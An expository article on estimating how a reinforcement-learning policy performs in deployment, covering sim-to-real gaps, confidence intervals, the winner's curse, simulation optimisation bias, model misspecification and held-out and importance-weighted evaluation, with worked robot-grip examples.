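# Estimating how a reinforcement-learning policy will perform outside the environment it was trained in

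## What is being estimated, and from which data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, using a numerical reward as feedback. The program learns a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes, possibly at random. The agent may be a robot arm, a controller that doses chemicals in a water-treatment plant, or a phone app that decides when to suggest a walk. Researchers mostly train policies in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm, and they usually report a score from that same simulator. But anyone who wants to use the policy needs to know how well it will do in the real setting. Estimating how well a fixed policy performs is called policy evaluation, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes from policy optimisation, the search for a better policy.

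### States, actions and returns

A robot arm must put a cup on a saucer. At each step the policy receives a camera image and picks a motor command, and the scene changes. The attempt ends after at most 20 steps, then somebody puts the cup back and a new attempt begins. One attempt is an episode, and the maximum number of steps is the horizon, H. The reward is 1 if the cup stands on the saucer at the end and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward of one episode, which is 1 or 0 in this task.

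The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) defines the episodic version as M = (S, A, P, R, H, d₁). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and H is the number of steps in an episode. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R gives the distribution of the reward, and d₁ is the distribution of starting states. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to include things like the cup's weight, which no camera image reveals. When the agent sees only part of the state, the process is partially observable. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that treating the whole history as the state always restores the Markov property,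 though such a state is often too large to work with.

Running a policy π in an environment M produces an episode with probability

d₁(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

and the policy's value is the average return over all the episodes that could occur:

J(π, M) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H], with actions from π and everything else from M.

For the cup task, J is the probability of success. J has two arguments, and it is easy to forget the second. A policy has no value on its own, only a value in some environment. (For tasks with no natural end, researchers multiply the reward at each later step by a further factor γ below 1. Gazi and colleagues read γ as the chance that the episode goes on for another step, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps when γ is 0.99.)

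### The one-step case

When H = 1, the agent sees a situation, acts once and collects a reward. This is called a contextual bandit, and the situation is the context. Many clinical and educational experiments have this form because they assign each participant to a treatment only once.

Suppose the arm only has to lift a cup, and it can grip the rim or the handle. The rim grip works 60% of the time on any cup, and the handle grip works 90% of the time on cups that have a handle. The policy grips the handle if there is one and the rim otherwise. If half the cups have handles, then J = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. If the robot moves to a canteen where one cup in five has a handle, J falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, even though the policy and the physics of gripping are the same.

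Suppose the evaluator has only the records of an older policy that always gripped the rim. The evaluator can accurately estimate the rim grip's success rate from those records, but they contain no handle grips. Since half the cups have handles, the new policy's value could lie anywhere between 0.30 and 0.80, and more records of the same kind would not narrow the range. The problem is harder when the task has more than one step, because each action also affects which states come next.

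### The estimated model and the deployment environment

M* is the deployment environment, the real setting in which people will use the policy, with its own distribution of situations. M̂ is the estimated model, a simulator whose dynamics or rewards are fitted to data or set by hand. It may be a physics engine, or a learned "world model" that generates the next camera image from the previous images and the action. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists lighting, object textures, contact physics and friction as the usual mismatches between M̂ and M* for robot arms.

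Suppose a simulated robot arm grasps a cup 90% of the time and, when it does, places it correctly 90% of the time. The policy's success rate in simulation, J(π, M̂), is then 0.81. The real cup is more slippery, so the two rates fall to 75% and 80%, and J(π, M*) is 0.60. The sim-to-real gap is the difference, 0.21. This gap tends to be larger for a policy chosen because it scored well in M̂, an effect known as the winner's curse.

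Some simulator scores are not meant to estimate J(π, M*). Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, argue that the field mixes up two uses of simulators. In what they call solving a simulator, the simulator is itself the problem, as in the search for the strongest Go player. The researcher may run a thousand copies in parallel, restart from any state, keep the best policy found along the way and report its expected return. In the other use, the simulator is a proxy for a setting where the agent will keep learning after it is deployed. There the agent gets one copy and no restarts, and the right measure is its average return during learning, including its mistakes. The two measures can differ widely. In one learning curve from the paper, a checkpoint saved early in the run scores about as well as many leading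 algorithms, but the agent gets steadily worse as it keeps learning.

Vandergrift and colleagues note that sim-to-real transfer is a separate use. An engineer trains a policy in a detailed simulator, then deploys it. If the policy stays frozen after deployment, the engineer needs J(π, M*). The frozen policy's average return in the simulator is the right kind of measurement, but it comes from the wrong environment. If the agent keeps learning, even a perfect estimate for the frozen policy can mislead, because exploratory actions can also lower the return.

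### What can separate a score from the truth

The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, the policy's actions and the environment's transitions. Any of these probabilities can differ between the evaluator's data and the deployment environment.

**Actions missing from the data.** The logged data may lack actions that the policy would take, as the rim-grip records do. Data coverage is the extent to which the log includes the states and actions that the policy under evaluation would visit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results on learning from a fixed log in which a coverage coefficient multiplies the number of episodes needed. When the coefficient is infinite, as it is for the handle grip, no amount of data is enough without further assumptions.

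**Other dynamics.** The slippery cup is an example, and so is a worn motor. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for a simulated running robot whose return was 5,751 under its training conditions. Random noise on its actions, which changes what follows from a given command, cut the return by 34%. Noise of the same numerical size on its observations cut it by 84%. The comparison is rough because equal noise levels need not be equally severe changes, but robustness to one was clearly a poor guide to robustness to the other. The severity of a change also matters. Two methods for learning from images, PIE-G and SGQN, each lost about 18% of their success rate under a mild change of camera view. Under a stronger change, PIE-G lost roughly 81% and SGQN 43%.

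**Other starting situations.** Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two shirt-folding policies from five fixed arrangements of the shirt. The policies' overall success rates were 72% and 80%, but both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from another. The overall rates therefore depend partly on the mix of arrangements, and a different mix in use would give different rates.

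The conditions a policy faces can change after it is tested. Kress-Gazit and colleagues later retested one of these policies, which had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of the arrangements. The lab had been reorganised in the meantime, and the policy failed all 8 new runs from the same four arrangements. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the probability of eight straight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400. Slower changes occur outside the lab. Gazi and colleagues describe how HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that encourages physical activity, was used first with sedentary adults in the American Midwest, then with adults with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and later with adults with obesity in the Southwest.

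"Distribution shift" in the broad sense covers all of these. Wibowo and colleagues use the phrase only for a change in the process that generates the data: the starting states, the sensors, the hardware or software that runs the policy, the dynamics or the reward. By their definition, neither thin data coverage nor a badly fitted model is a shift. This narrower definition separates problems that have different remedies. More varied data would settle the handle question but would not help with a lab that changes next month.

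### Bias, variance and confidence intervals

If the whole evaluation were repeated many times with fresh data, the estimates would vary. Bias is the difference between their average and the true value. Variance measures how much they scatter around that average, and its square root is the standard error. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

Ten thousand simulated episodes of the cup task give an estimate of about 0.81 with a standard error of 0.004, but the true value is 0.60. Twenty real trials give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.11. The real trials are therefore more accurate in this example, with a typical error of 0.11 against 0.21 for the simulator. If the sim-to-real gap were only 0.05, the simulator would be clearly more accurate, but an evaluator who has only the simulator cannot tell which case applies.

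A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments. Badithela and colleagues require this to hold for any number of trials, however small, which makes it a finite-sample guarantee. For returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives one such interval, the observed average plus or minus √(ln 40 / (2n)), where n is the number of independent trials. Twelve successes in twenty trials yield a wide interval of 0.60 ± 0.30.

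The textbook formula, 1.96 standard errors either side, gives a narrower 0.60 ± 0.21, but its 95% coverage is guaranteed only in the limit as n grows. A policy with a true success rate of 95% has a 36% chance of succeeding in all twenty trials. The formula then gives 1.00 ± 0.00, which excludes the true rate, so an interval labelled 95% is wrong more than a third of the time. The bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the same episodes, also has strong guarantees in the limit but none for a finite sample, as *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes. In the experiments of *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021), bootstrap intervals were tight and accurate with enough data but too narrow with 10 episodes, and the paper recommends the method for more than 50 episodes.

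Neither sort of guarantee removes bias. The ten thousand simulated episodes support a valid Hoeffding interval of 0.81 ± 0.014 for J(π, M̂), but the real value is far outside it. Intervals from real trials can be wrong in a similar way, because the guarantee assumes that the trials are independent draws from the situations the policy will meet.

### What the evidence costs

Simulated episodes are the easiest evidence to collect. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a learned simulator that re-ran a real-robot benchmark for eight policies in 100 hours on a single data-centre chip, and its ranking closely matched the real one. Such scores are still affected by every difference between M̂ and M*. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a modelling artefact.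 *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes generated videos in which the task succeeds although the real robot would have failed.

Simulation can also underestimate real-world performance. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports two tasks on which robots did better in reality than in simulation. For one of them, turning a mug upright, the likely cause was a time limit rather than the simulated physics. The limit cut off simulated attempts that a human operator would have let finish, and applying it to the real attempts lowered their success rate to about the level seen in simulation.

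Logged real episodes require no new data collection, and their dynamics are the real ones, at least as of the day of recording. They come from the policy that was running at the time, called the behaviour policy, while the evaluator wants to score a different target policy. Off-policy evaluation estimates the target policy's value from such data. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) recommends it where trying out the new policy would be impractical or unethical, which is common in medicine. Using logs does not correct for poor data coverage or for anything that has changed since the recording.

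New real-world trials correct an estimate the most, but they are also the hardest to collect. People have to reset the scene and record each outcome. Badithela and colleagues report that robotics studies usually run 20 to 40 trials, but according to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 independent trials per policy. When the policy interacts with a person, a bad action may do harm or make the person delete the app. People also have to decide what counts as success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe three of them watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table. Two judged it a failure and one a success.

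Even a careful set of trials covers only the starting situations the evaluator thought to include, on the days of the test. *Mulligan* (2026), an example of current practice, addresses this by scoring all competing policies from the same 50 starting states, none of which were used to collect data. It also alternates between the policies within one session so that a change in the lab affects them all alike.

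The table shows which methods can use each kind of evidence an evaluator may have. An importance weight is the probability of the logged actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy.

| Evidence held | Methods available | What stays uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated episodes only | Average the simulated returns, with a bound on the simulator's error if one exists | Every difference between simulator and deployment environment |
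| Logged episodes, with the behaviour policy's action probabilities | Reweight the logged returns by importance weights | Actions missing from the log; changes since recording |
| Logged episodes, without those probabilities | Fit a value function or a model to the log and score the policy with it | The same, plus the error of the fit |
| Logged episodes, some of them kept out of training and selection | Choose the policy on one part and score it on the held-out part by either of the log-based methods | Actions missing from the log; changes since recording |
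| Fresh real trials | Average the real returns, with a finite-sample confidence interval | Starting situations left out of the trials; changes after testing |
| Many simulated episodes and a few real trials from matching starts | Correct the simulated average by the mean difference between real and simulated outcomes | The same as for fresh real trials |

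## Why a policy scores too high in the model it was trained on

A simulator fitted to real data overestimates the success rates of some actions and underestimates those of others. These errors may partly cancel in the score of a policy chosen without the simulator. But a training algorithm searches for the policy with the highest simulated return, and a policy can get a high simulated return by relying on actions whose success rates the simulator overestimates. The trained policy's score therefore tends to be too high, even when the simulator is right on average.

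### The winner's curse

Suppose there are K options with true values v₁, …, v_K, and an evaluator has an unbiased estimate v̂ᵢ of each. Whatever the data turn out to be, the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for any particular option j. The same must then hold for the averages over repeated experiments:

E[max v̂ᵢ] ≥ E[v̂ⱼ] = vⱼ for every j, and so E[max v̂ᵢ] ≥ max vᵢ.

The option with the largest estimate may not be the best one, so its true value is at most max vᵢ. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value, on average, by at least as much as the inequality states. The excess disappears only if the best option always has the largest estimate.

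Suppose a robot arm can grip a cup in 20 ways, all of which succeed half the time. An engineer who doesn't know this tries each grip 25 times. Each observed success rate is an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.1, but the highest of the 20 is 0.685 on average.

The engineer now builds a simulator in which each grip succeeds at its observed rate, and trains a policy in it. The policy uses the grip with the highest observed rate. Over ten million simulated episodes it scores 0.68, with a 95% Hoeffding interval of ± 0.0004, but its real success rate is 0.50. All the information about that grip came from 25 real trials, and the simulated episodes add none.

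An interval based on the 25 real trials is also unreliable, because the engineer picked the grip after seeing the results. The textbook 95% interval for 17 successes, 0.68 ± 0.18, just includes the true rate, but the intervals for 18 or more successes exclude it. The best of 20 grips reaches 18 successes in 35% of such experiments, so the interval misses the true rate about that often.

The excess shrinks with more real trials per option and grows with more options. With 100 trials per grip, the winner's average score falls to about 0.59. With 1,000 grips and 25 trials each, it rises to 0.81. A reinforcement-learning algorithm usually searches over far more than 1,000 policies, but many of them share most of their actions. Their errors are therefore correlated, and the excess grows more slowly than it would for independent options.

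The excess also depends on how close the true values are. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers an analyst who estimates the values of three options, each with a standard error of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. If all three are worth the same, that estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If the true values are one standard error apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. If they are three standard errors apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The figures for unequal options come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed a simulation error that had understated the excess (0.22 instead of 0.54).

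In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described this idea in auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the oil. The term "winner's curse" comes from their work. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, traces the newer term "optimizer's curse" to Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, in which the analyst states in advance how much the true values are likely to vary, then pulls each estimate towards the overall mean. If the engineer believes that grips have success rates of about 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an observed rate of 0.68 becomes an estimate of 0.54. This removes the overestimate on average, whatever the selection rule, if the prior belief is about right. An engineer who starts with no idea how much grips vary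 gets much less correction.

### From one choice to many steps

With several steps, a score can be biased even when nobody has optimised anything. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, studied a fixed policy whose value an analyst computes from estimated transition probabilities. With a discount factor γ, the values from each starting state are

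V = (I − γP)⁻¹ R,

where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and R lists the expected rewards. V is linear in R, so unbiased errors in R average out. It is not linear in P, so unbiased errors in P do not.

Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step while it runs and breaks down for good with probability 0.1 after each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its value is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26. An analyst estimates the survival probability from ten observed steps. This estimate is unbiased, but the value computed from it is too high on average. Ten survivals out of ten give a value of 10.0, eight out of ten give 3.57, and the average over all possible outcomes is 6.40. If the reward is −1 per step instead, the average estimate is too pessimistic, at −6.40 against a true value of −5.26.

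The approximate formula for the bias in an earlier paper, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004), behaves in the same way. The bias is linear in the rewards, so reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of the bias. According to the formula, the bias is also usually much smaller than the standard deviation, and the paper concludes that correcting it is not useful. With data from a mail-order firm, the standard deviation was $0.28 on a value of $5.88 per customer, even though each estimate used about 1.5 million transactions.

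That advice applies to a fixed policy. When an algorithm chooses the policy by its estimated value, much of the random error in the estimates becomes bias. Each of the 20 grips had an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.1, but the estimate for the chosen grip was too high by 0.185.

### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same reasoning to policies trained in many simulators at once. Robotics researchers often vary the simulator's masses, friction coefficients and delays during training so that the policy does not depend on one setting, a technique known as domain randomisation. Let ξ be one complete setting, drawn from a distribution that the engineer chooses, and let θ be the policy's parameters. J(θ) is the policy's return averaged over all possible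 settings. Training uses only n of them, so the algorithm maximises

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) × [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)].

Muratore and colleagues define the simulation optimisation bias as

bₙ = E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of J(θ).

This bias is never negative, for the same reason as in the grip example. The policies correspond to the grips, and the sampled settings correspond to the trials.

On average, the bias cannot grow as n increases. Leaving out each of n + 1 settings in turn gives n + 1 averages over n settings, and the mean of these averages is the average over all n + 1 settings. Maximising this mean requires a single θ for all the averages, whereas maximising each average separately allows a different θ for each. The maximum of the mean is therefore at most the mean of the maxima. Taking expectations gives E[max Ĵₙ₊₁] ≤ E[max Ĵₙ].

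Nobody can compute bₙ directly, because it depends on the true optimum. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate the optimality gap of a candidate policy θᶜ, which is the return it gives up compared with the best policy:

G(θᶜ) = max J(θ) − J(θᶜ), with the estimate Ĝₙ(θᶜ) = max Ĵₙ(θ) − Ĵₙ(θᶜ).

If the candidate was chosen without using the n settings, the estimate exceeds the true gap by exactly bₙ on average, so it is conservative.

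In one toy example, a person lands at random on Mars or Venus in a catapult about to fire straight up. The person can adjust only the extension of the spring and wants to fly as low as possible. With 30 random draws of the planet, a candidate setting near the optimum for those draws sent the person 4.23 m higher than the best possible setting. The estimated gap was 4.97 m and the bias 0.911 m. The estimate exceeds the true gap by only 0.74 m, probably because the candidate was tuned on the same 30 draws, which improved its score.

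Muratore and colleagues built a training procedure, SPOTA, that uses the gap as a stopping rule:

1. Train a candidate policy on a set of randomly drawn simulators.
2. Train several reference policies, each on a fresh set of simulators, starting from the candidate's parameters.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on that reference policy's simulators, with the same random seeds, and record how much better the reference policy does. Where it does worse, substitute a better reference policy or count the difference as zero.
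4. Compute an upper confidence limit for the average difference by the bootstrap. If it is above a chosen threshold, start again with more simulators.

They tested the method on a plate that tilts to keep a ball centred and on a cart that balances a pole. The final upper limits on the gap were 46.42 for the plate and 55.14 for the cart, in units of return. They then ran each policy on the real machines, 40 times on the plate and 10 times on the cart. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two of the plate runs and in every cart run. Policies trained on randomised simulators mostly transferred, including those from EPOpt, an existing randomised method with no such stopping rule. The trials are therefore better evidence for randomisation than for the bound.

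The bound covers only simulators from the engineer's chosen distribution, and Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the real machine lies within that distribution. All the policies did worse on the real cart than expected from the simulations. The researchers attribute this to effects the simulator left out, such as wear on a plastic gear.

The choice of distribution matters for the 20 grips too. Suppose the engineer replaces the single fitted simulator with very many simulators, in which each grip's success rate varies over the range that its 25 trials support. If the engineer starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, a grip with 17 successes averages 18/27, or 0.67, across the simulators. The simulation optimisation bias is now almost zero, but the score is still 0.17 too high. With the narrower prior of 0.50 ± 0.05, the average would be about 0.54.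 The extra simulators help only to the extent that their distribution describes reality well.

### Planning further ahead

Errors in an estimated model do more damage when the algorithm plans over a longer horizon. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish two discount factors in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The task fixes γ_eval, which determines how much later rewards count in the final score. The planning algorithm uses its own factor, γ, to compute the best policy in the estimated model, and the engineer can set γ lower than γ_eval.

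With γ = 0 the algorithm considers only the immediate reward. If the rewards are known, errors in the estimated transitions cannot affect its choice, so only one policy can result, barring ties. As γ rises, more policies become optimal for some possible set of transition probabilities. Jiang and colleagues prove that for γ close enough to 1 their number is at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. When more policies could be chosen, there is more opportunity for the algorithm to choose one because estimation errors favor it.

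They also bound the planning loss, which is how much value the resulting policy gives up in the deployment environment compared with the best policy. If the data contain n samples of every action in every state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

R_max × (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2 R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √( ln(2|S||A||Π_γ| / δ) / (2n) ).

R_max is the largest possible reward, and Π_γ is the set of policies that could be optimal at γ. The left-hand term is the loss from short-sightedness, which falls to zero when γ reaches γ_eval. The right-hand term is the loss from estimation error, which grows with γ. Collecting more data shrinks only the right-hand term, so the best γ rises with the amount of data.

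The formula is more useful for the direction of the effect than for its size. With ten states, two actions, rewards of up to 1, γ_eval = 0.99, n = 20 and δ = 0.05, the two terms at γ = 0.5 are 98 and up to 4.7. Their sum is more than 100, which is already the most any policy can lose in such a task.

The experiments are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions, estimated a model of each from a few samples, and planned in it with different values of γ. As γ rose towards 0.99, the policy's score in the estimated model kept improving, but its value in the true environment improved at first and then got worse. In another experiment with 5 to 50 short episodes per task, the best γ averaged well below 0.99 at every data size and increased with more data.

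They found the same pattern in a planner that had an exact simulator but could only sample from it. On RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, an intermediate planning depth always gave the highest reward. The best depth increased as the number of simulated trajectories per decision rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

### A model that cannot fit, and a default that misleads

The errors so far have come from limited data, but some errors would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Suppose an engineer records grip forces of 2, 4 and 6 newtons and finds success rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A straight line fits these points exactly and predicts certain success at 9 newtons, so a policy trained on the line squeezes at 9 newtons and cracks the cup. A million more trials between 2 and 6 newtons would not correct the prediction, because the true curve is not a straight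 line and the data include no high forces.

Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2022), in *Biases in In Silico Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods*, measured the two kinds of error separately. In computer-aided drug design, researchers often fit a predictor of some chemical property to known molecules, train an agent to find molecules with a high predicted value, and report the value that the same predictor gives to the agent's molecules. Kajino and colleagues call this the plug-in estimate and split its bias into two parts:

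- The **reuse bias** is the difference between the score from the fitted predictor and the score from a predictor of the same type fitted to unlimited data from the same source. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of molecules in the data. If the fitted predictor is unbiased and the agent is optimal for it, this bias is never negative.
- The **misspecification bias** is the difference between the score from the unlimited-data predictor and the true value. It grows as the agent's molecules become less like those in the data.

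To measure both biases, the researchers needed to know each molecule's true property. They used the output of an existing predictor, which estimates how strongly a molecule acts on the human immune receptor CCR5, as that true value. The agent built each molecule by choosing one of 64 reaction templates and, if needed, one of about 150,000 commercially available reactants. The researchers fitted new predictors to between 64 and 8,192 molecules, and used another 100,000 to approximate unlimited data. With 128 molecules, the misspecification bias was about twice the reuse bias, and neither was negligible. Beyond 128 molecules, the reuse bias shrank as the sample grew.

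The agents trained on different samples chose similar molecules, and their true performance hardly varied. Kajino and colleagues concluded that the reuse bias in this experiment came mainly from fitting the predictor to a small sample rather than from using the same data twice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how large selection effects are in practice.

One study estimated the reuse bias with the bootstrap. It resampled the data 20 times, trained a new agent and a new predictor on each resample, and compared the new predictor's score for that agent with the original predictor's score. It then subtracted the average difference, which is the bias estimate, from the plug-in score. With 1,000 molecules, this method underestimated the bias but still made the score more accurate. It requires training 20 additional agents and does not correct for misspecification.

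Regularisation, which pulls uncertain estimates towards a default, can also make a policy score too high. Suppose an engineer adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every grip's record, so that a grip with few trials cannot get an extreme rate. This pulls each estimate towards 0.5. Grip A has 20 successes in 100 trials, so its estimate is 21/102, or 0.21. Grip B really works 5% of the time and failed in both of its trials, so its estimate is 1/4, or 0.25. The policy therefore uses grip B and scores 0.25 in the model, but it succeeds only 5% of the time. A grip that bad fails both trials 90% of the time, so the estimate is too high mainly because the default is too generous, not because of luck. With a default of zero, the policy would avoid grip B, but it would also avoid good grips that have had few trials.

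Kajino and colleagues regularised the policy instead of the predictor, penalising it for departing from the actions that produced the molecules in the data. A stronger penalty tended to reduce the misspecification bias, but the molecules also got worse. The user has to decide how much performance to give up for a more accurate score.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Checking that a model predicts well on test data does not always prevent this problem. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) showed this for reward functions learned from data. They measured regret, the difference between the best achievable value and the value of the policy that results from optimising the learned reward. They proved that a sufficiently low average test error guarantees low regret even in the worst case. But they also proved that for any fixed level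 of test error, there are realistic data distributions under which the regret can still be large. They call this an error-regret mismatch.

Both results can be true because "sufficiently low" depends on the data. Suppose an action appears in one of every thousand records, and its true reward is 0. The reward model gives it a reward of 1 and is correct about everything else, so its average error is 0.001. A policy that always takes this action scores 1 in the model but earns 0 in reality. If the average error were below 0.0001, the model could be wrong about this action by at most 0.1, so the policy's score could be at most 0.1 too high. If the action were ten times rarer, the average error would have to be ten times lower to guarantee the same limit.

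A common safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving too far from a reference policy. Language-model developers do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they fit the reward model to people's judgements of the language model's answers. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with such penalties.

### Training the simulator against the policy that would exploit it

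Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose changing how developers fit the simulator. The usual method minimises the average error of its one-step predictions. They instead look for the simulator whose largest error about any policy's value is as small as possible:

minimise over M̂ the maximum over π of | J(π, M*) − J(π, M̂) |.

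This is a game between a simulator and an adversary that searches for the policy with the most misleading score. When a model cannot fit everything, the objective affects which errors remain. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator fitted for average accuracy may model the task less accurately in order to predict the static better. The static does not affect any policy's return, so the new objective does not penalize errors in predicting it.

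Searching over all policies directly would take too much computation, so they turn the adversary's search into an ordinary reinforcement-learning task. The task has the real environment's dynamics, but the reward at each step is the size of the simulator's prediction error. They prove that the highest return in this task, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the largest gap between real and simulated values. The constant depends on how sharply the simulated value changes between nearby states. An agent trained on this task therefore finds the places where a policy could gain most from the simulator's errors.

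In each training cycle, a second network, the critic, learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones. The developer adjusts the simulator to reduce the differences the critic detects, then collects new real data where those differences are largest. In a small demonstration, an agent had to cross a wall through a narrow gap with a strong downward wind. Randomly collected data contained few passages through the gap, and the simulator was wrong about the wind there. The critic identified the area, the next rounds of data came mostly from it, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

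Dann and colleagues then compared prediction errors on five control tasks with between 3 and 23 state variables. The initial data under-represented the regions where the dynamics change abruptly, such as contact with the ground. In those regions, the new method's errors were 1.55 to 2.20 times lower than those of a standard fit. Its average error was lower on four of the tasks. On the fifth, a pendulum, its average error was higher than the standard fit's (0.076 versus 0.055), but its error in those regions was lower (0.081 versus 0.178). The standard fit used only the initial data, while the new method collected more, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the objective from the effect of better data.

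In another experiment, both methods could take a million steps in the target environment. The baseline collected its data with an agent that tried to maximise reward. Dann and colleagues then trained a fresh policy entirely inside each finished simulator and ran it in the target environment. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's simulators failed on three. However, the target environment was itself a physics simulator, and the experiment measured the policies' returns there, not how far their simulated scores were from those returns.

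The method also needs real data from the conditions where the simulator is least accurate. In a physics engine, collecting such data takes only computing time. On a physical robot, somebody would have to run a policy designed to reach those conditions, some of which may damage the robot.

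## Holding out data, and when that is not enough

The engineer with the 20 grips made the mistake of using the same 25 trials to pick a grip and to score it. Holding out some real trials for scoring removes that error. The resulting score is unbiased, but it can be very noisy when the held-out records come from a policy that mostly acted differently from the one being scored. Researchers often avoid this noise by fitting a model to the held-out data and scoring the policy with that model. A 2026 dispute about how to place refugees centered on whether such scores can be trusted.

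### Choosing on one part and scoring on the other

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the real data in two, keeping all the records of one episode, person or session together. If conditions drift, put the older records in the part used for choosing and the newer ones in the held-out part.
2. Make every choice with the first part only. This includes fitting the simulator, tuning the settings and picking the winner among the trained policies.
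3. Freeze the winner.
4. Score it on the held-out part, once.

Let D₁ be the part used for choosing, π̂ the policy that comes out, and Y₁, …, Y_m the returns that π̂ earns in m held-out episodes from the deployment environment. Given D₁, π̂ is one fixed policy, so

E[(Y₁ + … + Y_m)/m | D₁] = J(π̂, M*),

and averaging over all possible D₁ leaves an expected error of zero, whatever method picked the policy. Good luck in D₁ may decide which policy wins, but it does not make good luck in the held-out episodes any more likely.

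Suppose the engineer chooses a grip using 15 of each grip's 25 trials and keeps the other 10 for scoring. All the grips still work half the time. The winner's success rate in the choosing trials now averages 0.74, further above the true rate than the earlier 0.685 because each grip has fewer trials. In its 10 held-out trials the winner succeeds half the time on average, so the score is unbiased. However, its standard error is 0.16 and its 95% Hoeffding interval is ±0.43. The engineer does not have to widen this interval to account for the number of grips compared, however large.

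The example also shows why holding out old data is wasteful. Of the 200 trials the engineer set aside, 190 used grips other than the winning one. If all 200 had used the winning grip, the interval would have been ± 0.10.

The guarantee holds only the first time an engineer checks the held-out score. If they dislike the score and go back to try another grip, they have started using the held-out trials to choose the grip.

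### Scoring a new policy on old actions

Held-out records usually show what a behaviour policy b did, and the new policy π would often have done something else. In the one-step case each record has a context x, an action a and a reward r. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) multiplies each reward by the importance weight of the logged action:

Ĵ_IPW = (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, with wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ).

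Let Q(x, a) be the true average reward of action a in context x. For any context, the average of w × r over the logged actions is

Σₐ b(a | x) × [π(a | x) / b(a | x)] × Q(x, a) = Σₐ π(a | x) Q(x, a),

which is the value of the new policy in that context. The cancellation requires that b gave some probability to every action π might take. It also requires that the evaluator knows b, and that the policy did not depend on the held-out rewards.

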